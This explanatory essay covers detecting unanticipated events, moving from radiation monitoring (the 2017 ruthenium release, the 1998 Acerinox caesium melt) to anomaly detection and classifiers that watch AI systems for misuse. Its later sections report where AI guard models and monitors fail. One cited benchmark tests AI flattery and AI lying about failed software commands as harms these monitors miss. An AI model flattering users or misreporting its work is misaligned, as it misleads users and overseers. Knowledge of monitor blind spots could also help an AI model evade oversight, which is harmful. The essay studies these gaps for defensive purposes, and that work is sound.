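In October 2017, monitoring stations in most European countries reported radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air, although no government had announced a release. The stations measure radioactivity in the environment, often by drawing air through a filter and analysing what collects on it. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) reports concentrations from some tenths of a microbecquerel to more than 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre. At 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre, the ruthenium in about seven cubic metres of air produces one radioactive decay a second, which is harmless.

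Laboratories had no trouble identifying ruthenium-106, a well-known product of nuclear fission that was already on their lists, but nobody had planned for a release of ruthenium alone. A damaged reactor would normally release it with many other isotopes, whereas *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* notes that ruthenium was the only one present.

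The IAEA asked the European networks for their data, and about 70 experts eventually analysed more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Most stations took weekly readings, which can't show exactly when a plume arrived, but several dozen sites in Romania measured several times a day. Their readings showed a short plume crossing the country from east to west between 29 September and 3 October, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*.

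Masson and colleagues estimated that the ruthenium was about two years old, and its purity and chemistry suggested that it came from a late stage in the reprocessing of used nuclear fuel. Its amount and isotopes also fitted an attempt to make a large cerium-144 source for a neutrino experiment. They named Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant as the most likely origin, but neither Mayak nor any other Russian nuclear facility had reported an incident, according to the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International. Two inquiry meetings in 2018 ended without a verified explanation (The Watchers, 2019).

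Because the stations had kept their filters, researchers could ask new questions later. Zok, Sterba and Steinhauser (2018), in *Chemical and radioanalytical investigations of 106Ru-containing air filters from Vienna*, compared filters from the release with one from 2007. They looked for 28 elements and found no sign that the release had included detectable amounts of other materials. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, measured stable ruthenium on filters from before, during and after the release and concluded that the release was consistent with civilian nuclear work.

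### The source melted at Acerinox

Air filters had also registered a 1998 release that automatic monitors missed. On 30 May the Acerinox steelworks at Los Barrios, near Algeciras in southern Spain, melted a caesium-137 source hidden in its scrap. Congreso de los Diputados (1998) records the testimony about the accident that Kindelán, the president of Spain's nuclear regulator, gave to a parliamentary committee a month later.

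Acerinox had anticipated that scrap might be radioactive and had voluntarily installed radiation gates to check incoming loads. The scrap melted that day came from abroad, and Kindelán reported that the gate at the port was out of use from 25 May to 2 June. Nuclear Engineering International suggested instead that the company had probably screened the scrap while the source was still inside its shielding. Kindelán's account is better evidence because it came from the investigation and gives exact dates. But he also acknowledged that heavy shielding can hide a source from a working gate, so the gate might have missed this one even if it had been in service.

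None of Europe's automatic radiation networks raised an alarm after the melt, because they were set to respond to dangerous levels and this release was far weaker. The first alarm came on 2 June, when an empty truck with traces of caesium on it passed a working radiation gate at the steelworks. The company did not tell the regulator until 9 June because it wanted to confirm and measure the problem first. Meanwhile, about six trucks took dust from the works to waste plants in two other provinces, and the plants then needed decontamination. Kindelán thought a call within 24 hours might have limited this to one truck.

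A station in Toulon, in southern France, removed an air filter on 2 June after a week of sampling. By 11 June the French knew it held about 1,000 times the usual amount of caesium. A filter at Palomares, in south-eastern Spain, held about 100 times the usual amount. Neither reading exceeded the natural background radiation, so the caesium would have been hard to detect with a monitor that measures all radiation together. But a filter collects dust from a large volume of air, and a laboratory can then measure the caesium separately.

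News of the French result reached the Spanish regulator's emergency room on the evening of 11 June. Staff checked the automatic networks and found nothing abnormal. The regulator already had an inspector at Acerinox, but nobody had told the emergency room, and officials did not connect the two reports until the next morning. They then informed the public. Bloch von Blottnitz, a member of the European Parliament, called the delay surprising in a parliamentary question, *Radioactive gas emission from the Acerinox factory, Cadiz, Spain* (1998).

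Kindelán treated the link between Algeciras and the caesium in France and Italy as a working hypothesis. French and Spanish wind models contradicted each other, and an Austrian colleague had told him the caesium could not have come from Algeciras. Estimates of the source's strength also varied. Workers had recovered material with 4 curies of activity, while Spanish experts estimated a total of 8 to 80 curies and the French suggested about 100. Doctors and technicians examined 376 workers and found measurable caesium in six, whose doses were at most about 1/200 of the annual limit for the public.

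Spanish authorities, companies and trade unions then agreed on voluntary rules for checking scrap, which the IAEA's *The Spanish Protocol for Collaboration on the Radiation Monitoring of Metal Materials* (1999) describes. In June 2023 another Spanish steelworks, at Narón, melted a caesium source. Again a gate alarm went off as a truck was leaving with furnace dust, according to Kallanish's *Radioactive alert halts Spanish Megasa Narón plant* (2023). This case alone doesn't show that the rules had failed, because a source that a gate stops on arrival rarely makes the news.

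### What the successful monitors had in common

Each successful monitor measured something that many different events can change. Bombs, fallout, medical sources and explosions in distant galaxies all produce gamma rays, so a detector built for one of them may respond to another. The detector also has to be sensitive enough. Europe's automatic networks missed the caesium in 1998 because they could not detect such low levels of radiation.

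A low, stable background helped at Forsmark, where arriving workers normally carried no radioactivity on their shoes, and in 2017, when the air should have contained practically no ruthenium. The Vela satellites lacked this advantage because they had a great many false triggers, but Klebesadel separated the bursts from the noise by comparing data from different satellites. In each case there was some way to tell the event from ordinary variation, and a quiet background is only the easiest.

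Stored data mattered most when people were slow to understand what a monitor had detected. The Vela team could go back to a two-year-old record, and the ruthenium researchers could go back to filters. At Los Alamos, a photograph was enough to find the truck. The Forsmark staff hardly needed a record because the fallout was still on the ground and they could measure it again. Operators could monitor the first Vela satellites only part of the time, so some early data never reached Earth and nobody can now search it for bursts.

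Someone also had to be free to follow up a reading that was not their main concern. Klebesadel's group was mainly responsible for checking that the satellites worked, and Eckhardt says the group could not give high priority to searching for an unknown phenomenon. People at Acerinox did investigate, but the company did not share its suspicion for a week.

These conditions do not guarantee success. The pressure spike at Three Mile Island met most of them, and experienced staff still dismissed it.

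### The events nobody noticed

A collection of successes can also make an irrelevant condition look important. If 80% of all monitors store their raw data and storage makes no difference to detection, about 80% of the successful detections will still come from monitors that store data. A reader who sees only the successes may conclude that storage caused them. To check whether it did, the reader would need to know how often monitors with and without stored data miss events.

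The Juárez steel is a poor basis for estimating how often monitoring on American roads detects such shipments. If a truck carries about 20 tons, the 500 tons made up 25 truckloads, and one truck set off an alarm before anyone knew about the problem. But that alarm led the authorities to stop the shipments, so there would have been only one initial detection whenever it came. The 1 in 25 also depends on the driver's mistake. Had the driver taken the right road, more steel would have arrived before the first alarm, if there had been one at all.

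Kindelán counted 24 known cases since 1983 in which somebody melted a caesium source. In nine of them, investigators never established the origin or strength of the source. He warned that other melts might have gone undetected. Because nobody knows how many did, the detection rate can't be calculated from these 24 cases.

Comparing the records of two independent monitors can sometimes provide an estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose one catches 20 events, the other catches 15, and five are on both lists. The second monitor has caught a quarter of the first one's events. If it also catches a quarter of all events, its 15 imply a total of about 60. The two lists contain 30 different events, so both monitors missed about 30. The method assumes that every event is equally easy to catch. If both monitors tend to miss weak or heavily shielded sources, the true total is higher than 60.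 The estimate also excludes any event that neither monitor can register.

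## Flagging whatever departs from normal, and what it costs

The detectors on the later Vela satellites started recording whenever the gamma-ray count rose, so they captured gamma-ray bursts before anyone knew these existed. Anomaly detection similarly flags departures from normal, but across any number of measurements, so it can catch events that a list of threats leaves out. At the same false-alarm rate, however, it catches fewer of the listed threats than a detector built for them, and it also flags unusual but harmless events.

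### Building an anomaly detector

A designer can build a monitor that flags departures from normal without any examples of threats. The designer first collects readings from a period when, as far as anyone knows, nothing was wrong. If something was wrong after all, it becomes part of the definition of normal. The designer then fits a model to those readings, which may be as simple as an average and a spread for each measurement. The monitor scores each new reading by how badly it fits the model. To set the threshold, the designer scores a second batch of normal readings and chooses a value that, for example, only one in a thousand of their scores exceeds.

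A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reading lies from the centre of the normal readings, in units of their spread in that direction. If μ is the average reading and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the measurements vary separately and together, the squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Detection can improve a lot when the distance measure allows for the spread of the normal data. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) converted 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A randomly chosen toxic text was farther from the centre of the safe texts than a randomly chosen safe one in 94% of comparisons by Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread, but in only 73% by ordinary distance.

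### The hot room again

In the smoke monitor example, smoke density x and temperature y are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, so the squared distance is x² + y². Under normal conditions, the probability that it exceeds a value t is exp(−t/2). For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, t must be 2 ln 1000, or about 13.8. The monitor therefore raises an alarm for any reading outside a circle of radius 3.7.

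The hot, smoke-free room at (0, 8) scores 64, far above the threshold, and the monitor catches almost all such events. Exceptionally clear air at (−4, 0) scores 16 and also sets off the alarm. That might be a nuisance alarm, or the smoke sensor might be broken.

A typical smouldering fire at (4, 0) also scores 16, only just above the threshold. The distance detector catches about 66% of these fires, compared with 82% for the likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood-ratio test raises false alarms only on smoky readings, so its limit can be as low as 3.09. The distance detector has the same false-alarm rate, but spread over every direction, so its limit is 3.7 in each.

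### A hundred measurements

The loss is much greater when the monitor takes more measurements. Suppose it takes 98 more, all independent with a standard deviation of 1 and unaffected by the fire. The likelihood-ratio test ignores them, so it still catches 82% of fires. The distance detector adds up the squares of all 100 measurements.

Under normal conditions, each measurement adds an average of 1 to the score, with a variance of 2. The total therefore averages 100, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14, and the threshold for 0.1% false alarms rises to 149.4. A fire still adds only 16, bringing the average score to 116, so recall falls to about 3%.

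With two measurements, the normal score had a standard deviation of 2, so the fire's 16 points stood out clearly. With 100, the same 16 points are barely more than one standard deviation, because the random variation grows with the square root of the number of measurements. The monitor then misses even the hot room about a quarter of the time. An event that changes a single measurement has to shift it by about seven standard deviations for the monitor to have an even chance of detecting it.

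The detector is better at catching events that affect many measurements. If an event moved all 100 by just one standard deviation, the detector would catch it more than 98% of the time. Removing irrelevant measurements would make the fire easier to detect, but the designer has to know which ones are irrelevant, and that depends on the event.

### Changes in what is normal

A model of normal readings also goes out of date. For example, rain raises the gamma count near the ground by washing the radioactive decay products of radon out of the air. In the room with two measurements, if summer raises the usual temperature by one standard deviation, the distance detector's false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. If the temperature rises by two standard deviations, the rate exceeds 6%. The likelihood-ratio test does not use temperature, so warm weather does not affect it, but a drift in smoke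 density would.

One remedy is to keep learning what is normal. *Spatially-Aware Temporal Anomaly Mapping of Gamma Spectra* (2014) describes SCRAM, a radiation-mapping system that uses earlier readings to estimate the background at each location and how much it varies. Bandstra and Abgrall (2023), in *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors*, propose that each outdoor detector learn its own background and the effect of rain, then sort new spectra into static, rain and anomalous groups for further analysis. But if a system constantly updates its background, it can absorb a leak that grows slowly enough.

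### Unusual but harmless

Even with a perfect model of normal conditions, an anomaly detector can only show that a reading is unusual. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this a central objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), an essay on detecting intrusions into computer networks. Researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, but few organisations relied on them. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to earlier examples than at finding things unlike them. Ordinary network traffic also varies enormously, and every alarm takes up an analyst's time. They described a "semantic gap" between reporting unusual traffic and telling the analyst whether somebody is attacking. Among other things, they advised keeping a detector's task narrow, which makes alarms easier to interpret but brings back some of the dependence on expected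 threats.

From July 2018 to October 2019, nineteen sensors on traffic lights in Northern Virginia recorded a gamma-ray spectrum every second. Hoteling, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *An analysis of gamma-ray data collected at traffic intersections in Northern Virginia*, used an algorithm to flag spectra that did not fit a sensor's usual background, and it marked 86,165 anomalies. About 40% of those in the first 30 days began with a sudden drop in the gamma-ray count, which indicated an instrument error. After the researchers removed such errors and the data from sensors that had lost their calibration, 48,974 anomalies remained, or nearly seven per sensor per day.

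Most of these anomalies came from real radioactive material used for ordinary purposes. Two analysts labelled the first month's anomalies, and the researchers trained a model on those labels to classify the rest. It assigned 90% to four isotopes. Three of them, technetium-99m, fluorine-18 and iodine-131, are common in medicine, and a patient can set off a roadside sensor on the way home from a hospital. The fourth, caesium-137, is common in gauges on construction sites. Alarms were much rarer at weekends and peaked just after noon. Raising the alarm threshold would have removed the weakest signals first, whether or not they were harmless.

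The researchers also had drivers take known sources past the sensors. The anomaly detector flagged cobalt-60, which was not on the labelling model's fixed list. The labelling model then misidentified it every time, usually as rain, because the first month's data had not included that isotope.

### Foreign data that look more normal than normal data

So far, the foreign readings have at least received high anomaly scores, but with complex data such as images, they can score lower than normal ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained neural networks to estimate how likely an image is. Such a network should give low likelihoods to images unlike its training data, so it should work well as an anomaly detector.

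A network called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Likelihood was measured in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value of each pixel, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

| Training images | Unseen images of the same kind | Foreign images |
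|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the network assigned a higher likelihood to the foreign images than to images of the kind it had learned. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of about 1.1 bits per value is roughly 3,300 bits for the whole image. An alarm for unlikely images would therefore flag photographs of dogs far more readily than house numbers. Two other types of network produced the same result, but a network trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the photographs.

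Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected a term in Glow's calculation that corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space of images. This term did favour the house numbers, but the problem remained when they rebuilt the network so that the correction was the same for every image. Averaging five separately trained networks did not remove the problem either.

Their eventual explanation was that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Using a quadratic approximation, they showed that the rebuilt network should assign the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs, whatever its parameters. They also found that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, and that images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. The derivation does not cover the other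 networks, but the grey images support a similar explanation for the original version of Glow.

The hundred-measurement monitor has the same weakness. Its normal readings have squared distances of around 100, and only about one in a thousand falls below 62. If a fault halves the random variation in every measurement, the squared distance drops to about 25. This almost never happens in normal conditions, yet the monitor scores the reading as exceptionally normal. The centre is the most likely single point, but almost no readings occur near it because there is so little space there. Ganguly and colleagues found the same pattern in real text, where safe texts, each represented by 1,024 numbers, formed a hollow shell around their average.

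Researchers have proposed several fixes:

- A typicality test raises an alarm when the likelihood is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. This would catch the fault that halves the variation.
- A likelihood ratio compares the main network with a second one that captures general features of the data, so that simple images lose their advantage.
- An input-complexity score makes a similar correction by allowing for how easily an image can be compressed.
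- Outlier exposure trains the network on examples of foreign data. It reduced the problem with house numbers, but somebody has to choose the examples.

Ganguly and colleagues, who propose a rival method, think likelihood ratios and typicality tests still struggle when the data have many dimensions. The choice of test images also affects results. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) attributes misleading results to a distribution mismatch in the house-number collection. The result for clothing and handwritten digits does not depend on that collection.

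### What theory can guarantee

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine whether any method could work for every kind of foreign data. They assume that an algorithm trains only on labelled normal data. It must then sort new normal inputs into their known classes and put everything else into a single "foreign" class. They call the problem learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible for its type of model. This must hold for every combination of normal and foreign data under consideration.

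If all possible combinations are included, no model that can make a real choice between normal and foreign can learn the problem. When some inputs could be either, the best decision depends on how common foreign inputs are and what they look like. Normal training data contain no information about either, so collecting more of them does not help.

Fang and colleagues prove that the problem can remain unlearnable even when normal and foreign inputs never overlap. They show that, without overlap, standard fully connected neural networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible images in the CIFAR-10 format, so meeting it offers little practical reassurance.

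Other results are positive. If the normal data can come from only a finite number of distributions, the problem is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single model can come as close as desired to the lowest error on the normal data and on every kind of foreign data at once. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector and that different settings need different algorithms. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the earlier theory too pessimistic. Several of the negative results become positive if the amount of training data needed is allowed to depend on the particular problem. However, a designer who does not know what the foreign data look like may be unable to tell how much training data is enough.

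### Unfamiliar text

Language models also receive unfamiliar inputs, many of them harmless. *AP-OOD* (2026) cites a program that had learned to summarise BBC articles and often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Detecting such inputs lets the system warn the user that it has no reliable answer.

Ganguly and colleagues tried to detect harmful text by training on only safe prompts, about 40,000 of them. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, their method could catch 95% of the harmful texts while flagging 2% of safe prompts. But the safe prompts were instructions and questions for chatbots, so the method may partly have learned to tell tweets from instructions. On MaliciousInstruct, whose harmful texts are themselves instructions, catching 95% meant flagging at least 59% of safe prompts.

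In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested adding anomaly detection to a guard model, a classifier that learns from conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Existing guard models are trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. The researchers therefore trained their own on a restricted set of conversations and tested it on seven kinds of harmful behaviour they had left out, such as extreme flattery and lying about a failed software command.

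At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of only 38.8% of the seven new kinds. Adding two anomaly scores raised the average to 45.7%. The scores were the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal activity from its usual pattern, and perplexity, which measures how surprising the words are. But recall on insecure computer code rose only from zero to 0.6%, and recall on one kind of lying about software commands rose only from 0.6% to 0.7%. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity works poorly when only a few words in a conversation are surprising, because averaging over the whole text dilutes them, much as the 98 irrelevant measurements diluted the fire's smoke reading.

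They also translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis score it flagged 98.4%. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to familiar conversations. If 2% of a service's harmless traffic were as unfamiliar as the Swahili, the monitor would flag nearly 3% of all harmless conversations. A fair comparison would let the guard model alone raise as many false alarms. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the normal data cut the share of Swahili conversations flagged to 7.6% without reducing average recall on the new kinds of harm.

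### Dividing the alarm budget

The SCRAM developers planned to follow guidelines that allow less than one false alarm an hour, or under 1.7% of one-minute readings. A monitor with two detectors must split such an allowance between them. In the simplest arrangement, each detector has its own threshold and either can raise the alarm. The table shows the smoke monitor's recall when the total false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%.

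| Alarm rule | Fire, 2 measurements | Hot room, 2 measurements | Fire, 100 measurements | Hot room, 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio only | 82% | 0.1% | 82% | 0.1% |
| Distance only | 66% | nearly 100% | 3% | 75% |
| Both, 0.05% each | 76% | nearly 100% | 76% | 68% |

Splitting the allowance equally lowers recall on the expected fire by six percentage points, but lets the monitor catch most hot rooms. The loss is small because halving a detector's false alarms requires only a slight change in its threshold, from 3.09 to 3.29 for the likelihood-ratio test. A slight change is enough because the readings are Gaussian, and the loss can be larger when extreme normal readings are more common.

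Feng and colleagues instead added the scores together, giving the anomaly score a weight λ:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score.

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at the 1% false-alarm rate. If the guard model were a perfect likelihood-ratio test, this rule would prevent any use of the anomaly score, because any change to the alarm region would lower recall. Real guard models are imperfect, and recall on familiar harm rose slightly, to 91.1%. The rule protects against listed threats, but it allows better detection of unlisted ones only if recall on the listed ones doesn't fall. An organisation that worries more about unlisted events could accept slightly lower recall on listed threats, as in the table.

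If the organisation knew how often each kind of event occurred and how much harm it did, it could divide the allowance between the two detectors so that the last alarm investigated from each prevented the same expected harm. Nobody has those figures for unanticipated events, or even recall figures like those in the hot-room columns.

The budget also has to cover nuisance alarms, which a threshold set on normal data does not control. Nineteen sensors with seven anomalies a day each, as in Virginia, would produce about 133 alarms a day. Investigating them at 15 minutes each, roughly the time American ports saved per alarm, would take 33 hours of work a day. A second detector can reduce this work by sorting the anomalies. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) describes a system that flags any change in the spectrum and leaves users to check the result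 with an isotope identifier. If the Virginia team had investigated only the 10% of anomalies outside the four common isotopes, the work would have fallen to about three hours a day. But the team would have ignored a stolen caesium source, and if it had also dismissed everything labelled as rain, it would have missed most of the cobalt.

Grouping similar anomalies also saves time. Bandstra and Abgrall propose clustering them and using each cluster to build a template for later identification. A reviewer could then investigate a few examples from each group, adding dangerous kinds to the list of threats and harmless kinds to the normal data. However, if harmless Swahili conversations are added to the normal data, a harmful conversation in Swahili also looks more normal, and the guard model may have to catch it without the detector's help.

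## Classifiers that watch AI systems for listed kinds of misuse

The guard models in those experiments are misuse classifiers, which score an AI system's inputs or outputs for harmful use. For most of them, the specification is a harm taxonomy, a list of categories such as violence, fraud and self-harm. Many also give a general verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", unlike an isotope identifier, which can only choose from its library. In principle, "unsafe" could cover a harm that nobody listed. Several research groups have tested how well this works, with mixed results.

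### From a list of harms to a blocked message

In the usual arrangement, described in *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a classifier checks each prompt against a set of safety policies before the AI system receives it. If the classifier finds a violation, the service blocks the prompt. Otherwise the AI system writes a response, and the classifier checks the response together with the prompt before the user sees it.

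To build a classifier, developers define the categories, collect examples of harmful and harmless text, label them and train a model on the labels. Labelling by hand is expensive, so many developers use language models to write and label the examples. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for finance, medicine and law in *EXPGUARD*. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmful prompts about them. They also generated harmless questions from Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. Three language models from different companies then sorted the examples into 13 harm categories and an "unharmful" class. The researchers kept an example only if at least two of the models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialised examples. Adding material from general sources brought the dataset to 58,928 examples.

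The researchers discarded prompts that all three models considered harmful but placed in three different categories. This keeps unclear labels out of the training data, but it also removes harms that do not fit the categories well, which are probably the closest thing in the data to unanticipated events.

After training, the developers choose a threshold. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small classifier on prompts that people had typed into public chatbots. Its recall was 89.5%, but its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was only 54%. Researchers often combine the two figures into an F1 score:

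F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Islam and Surdeanu's classifier had an F1 of 67%, and choosing a better threshold raised it to 75% without retraining.

Depending on the score, the service may then block the message, log it, or send it to a human reviewer. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme in which the service automatically blocks or passes the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to review. This works only if the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. An overconfident classifier can let harmful messages pass without review, while an underconfident one sends reviewers too many messages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is called the expected calibration error. Every public classifier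 that Pham and colleagues tested had an error of more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input.

### Three ways to supply the list

A fixed-category model learns its list of categories during training. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Fastino Labs. The model receives the text and the names of 14 harm categories and a "benign" label, and calculates a separate probability for each label. It reports every label with a probability of at least 0.5, or the most probable label if none reaches 0.5. It also gives a general verdict of safe or unsafe. The service treats a prompt as unsafe if that verdict is "unsafe" or the model reports any harm category.

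These probabilities do not have to add up to one, so the model can give every category a low score, unlike a softmax classifier limited to harm categories. An unlisted harm can raise an alarm only if it resembles one of the 14 categories or the unsafe training examples in general.

Other models receive their policy at run time. With RSafe, built by Zheng and colleagues, the operator writes the categories into the model's instructions, and the model generates step-by-step reasoning about the text before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues started with a general language model of 7 billion parameters and trained it on about 10,000 public examples. They rewarded correct verdicts in the required format but did not grade the reasoning. If an operator becomes concerned about copyright, for example, they can add a copyright category without retraining the model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge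 that this flexibility is of little use if the operator cannot identify or describe the harm.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in 2025, also start from written rules, but the classifiers learn them from training examples. The developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate many examples of both. The developers then train one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier updates its score as the AI system writes, so the service can stop an answer partway through. To cover a new harm, the developers must change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. This takes longer than editing RSafe's instructions, but the classifier learns from many examples of the new harm instead of just a description. Anthropic's rules mainly concerned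 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a classifier built from them would be unlikely to flag insurance fraud, for example.

### False positives and computing costs

Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the AI system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that runs a light check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. It reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, with one-fortieth of the computing used by a version that ran the heavier classifier on everything. A service with a million conversations a day would have 3,800 extra refusals at the earlier rate and 500 refusals at the later one. Anthropic measured both rates on its own service,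 so they may differ on services with a different mix of users.

Smaller classifiers can be fast. On a high-end AI chip, Islam and Surdeanu's smallest model took about 8 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 59 milliseconds for a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard. The Llama Guard figure comes from another research group that used the same kind of chip. Zaratiana and colleagues, who work for the company that makes GLiGuard, report that it is up to 17 times as fast as much larger classifiers.

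Training data can affect false positives more than the model's design. Islam and Surdeanu tested their classifier on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Their large model wrongly flagged 22% of these prompts after training on one public dataset, but only 1.6% after training on another. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so neither figure estimates the false positive rate in ordinary use.

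### Stating what counts as harmful

Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on WildGuardTest, a public dataset that has its own harm categories and was not used in training. They ran RSafe once with its usual 18 categories and once with the dataset's. The table gives results for ordinary prompts and leaves out those written to get past a classifier.

| Classifier | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.163 | 57.9% |
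| ShieldGemma (Google) | 0.595 | 73.1% |
| RSafe, usual categories | 0.845 | 87.1% |
| LlamaGuard (Meta) | 0.872 | 89.3% |
| RSafe, the dataset's categories | 0.899 | 91.1% |

With its usual categories, RSafe did slightly worse than LlamaGuard, so step-by-step reasoning gave it no clear advantage on these prompts. When the operator gave it the dataset's categories of harm instead, its error rate fell from 12.9% to 8.9%, a drop of nearly a third with no change to the model. The other classifiers did not get these categories, so it is unfair to compare them with RSafe's best score.

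The low scores also depend partly on what each developer meant by "harmful". In another dataset that Zheng and colleagues discuss, someone asks how to live in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent or being noticed. The dataset labels this as criminal planning, but ShieldGemma did not flag it, which Zheng and colleagues count as a failure to recognise a new kind of harm. However, ShieldGemma's developers trained it on only four categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. A person who fully understood the question might still call it safe under those categories.

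### Roblox's rules

Definitions differ even more at Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children. Its rules forbid profanity, discussion of political figures and attempts to direct users to other websites, all of which many services for adults allow. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) present Roblox Guard, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They say it can generalise to taxonomies it has not seen. It took 870 milliseconds on average to check a typical input.

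They also published a test set of 2,872 prompts and responses. Three policy experts labelled each response, and at least two had to agree on a label. The experts found violations in 892 responses. These are the F1 scores on this set:

| Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% |
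| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% |
| Roblox Guard trained without synthetic data | 20.3% |

Nandwana and colleagues say that Roblox Guard did well without tuning for this task, but they had generated much of its training data by giving a language model a document with all of Roblox's safety categories and definitions. When they trained the model only on public datasets, its score fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. The higher score therefore measures performance on rules the model had trained on, and the lower score is closer to its performance on unfamiliar rules. Their method supplies a taxonomy with each text, but this was evidently not enough for the version trained on public data.

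Differences in definition explain some of the low scores, but probably not all of them. About 45% of the violations, 397 of 892, fall under headings that appear in many taxonomies: illegal goods, terrorism, hate speech, threats, violence, self-harm and child exploitation. A classifier that flagged exactly those 397 would have an F1 of about 62%. Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5%, so it caught about 16 violations if it raised no false alarms, and at most about 51 if it flagged every harmless response. Either way, it must have missed most of the 397. Roblox may define those headings more strictly because so many of its users are children, or Llama Guard may have failed to recognise the harm, and the F1 score is not enough to determine which.

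GPT-4o's score of 66.3% is evidence that a general language model can apply unfamiliar rules. A classifier that catches only violations under the common headings could score at most 62%, so GPT-4o must also have caught some violations of rules more specific to Roblox.

The test set contains few examples of the less familiar harms. Scams, requests for donations, paid random items and two kinds of forbidden advertising have only 19 examples between them, and intellectual property has one. A classifier could miss all 20 and its overall score would hardly change.

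Nandwana and colleagues also tested Roblox Guard on four public datasets that they had not used for training. Its F1 score was the highest of the seven classifiers on Toxic Chat (79.1%) and SafeRLHF (69.9%), third on HarmBench (85.7%) and sixth on XSTest (86.4%). These datasets mostly cover familiar subjects such as violence, hate speech and crime, so they test unfamiliar wording more than unfamiliar harms.

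### Rules from eight fields

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 classifiers on a much wider range of rules. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including social media, finance, law and education. A language model wrote examples that broke a particular rule and an equal number of harmless examples on the same topic, so a classifier could not do well just by reacting to the topic.

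Performance varied widely between categories. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all the classifiers was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The classifiers mostly missed identity misrepresentation even though Instagram's published policy already named and forbade it.

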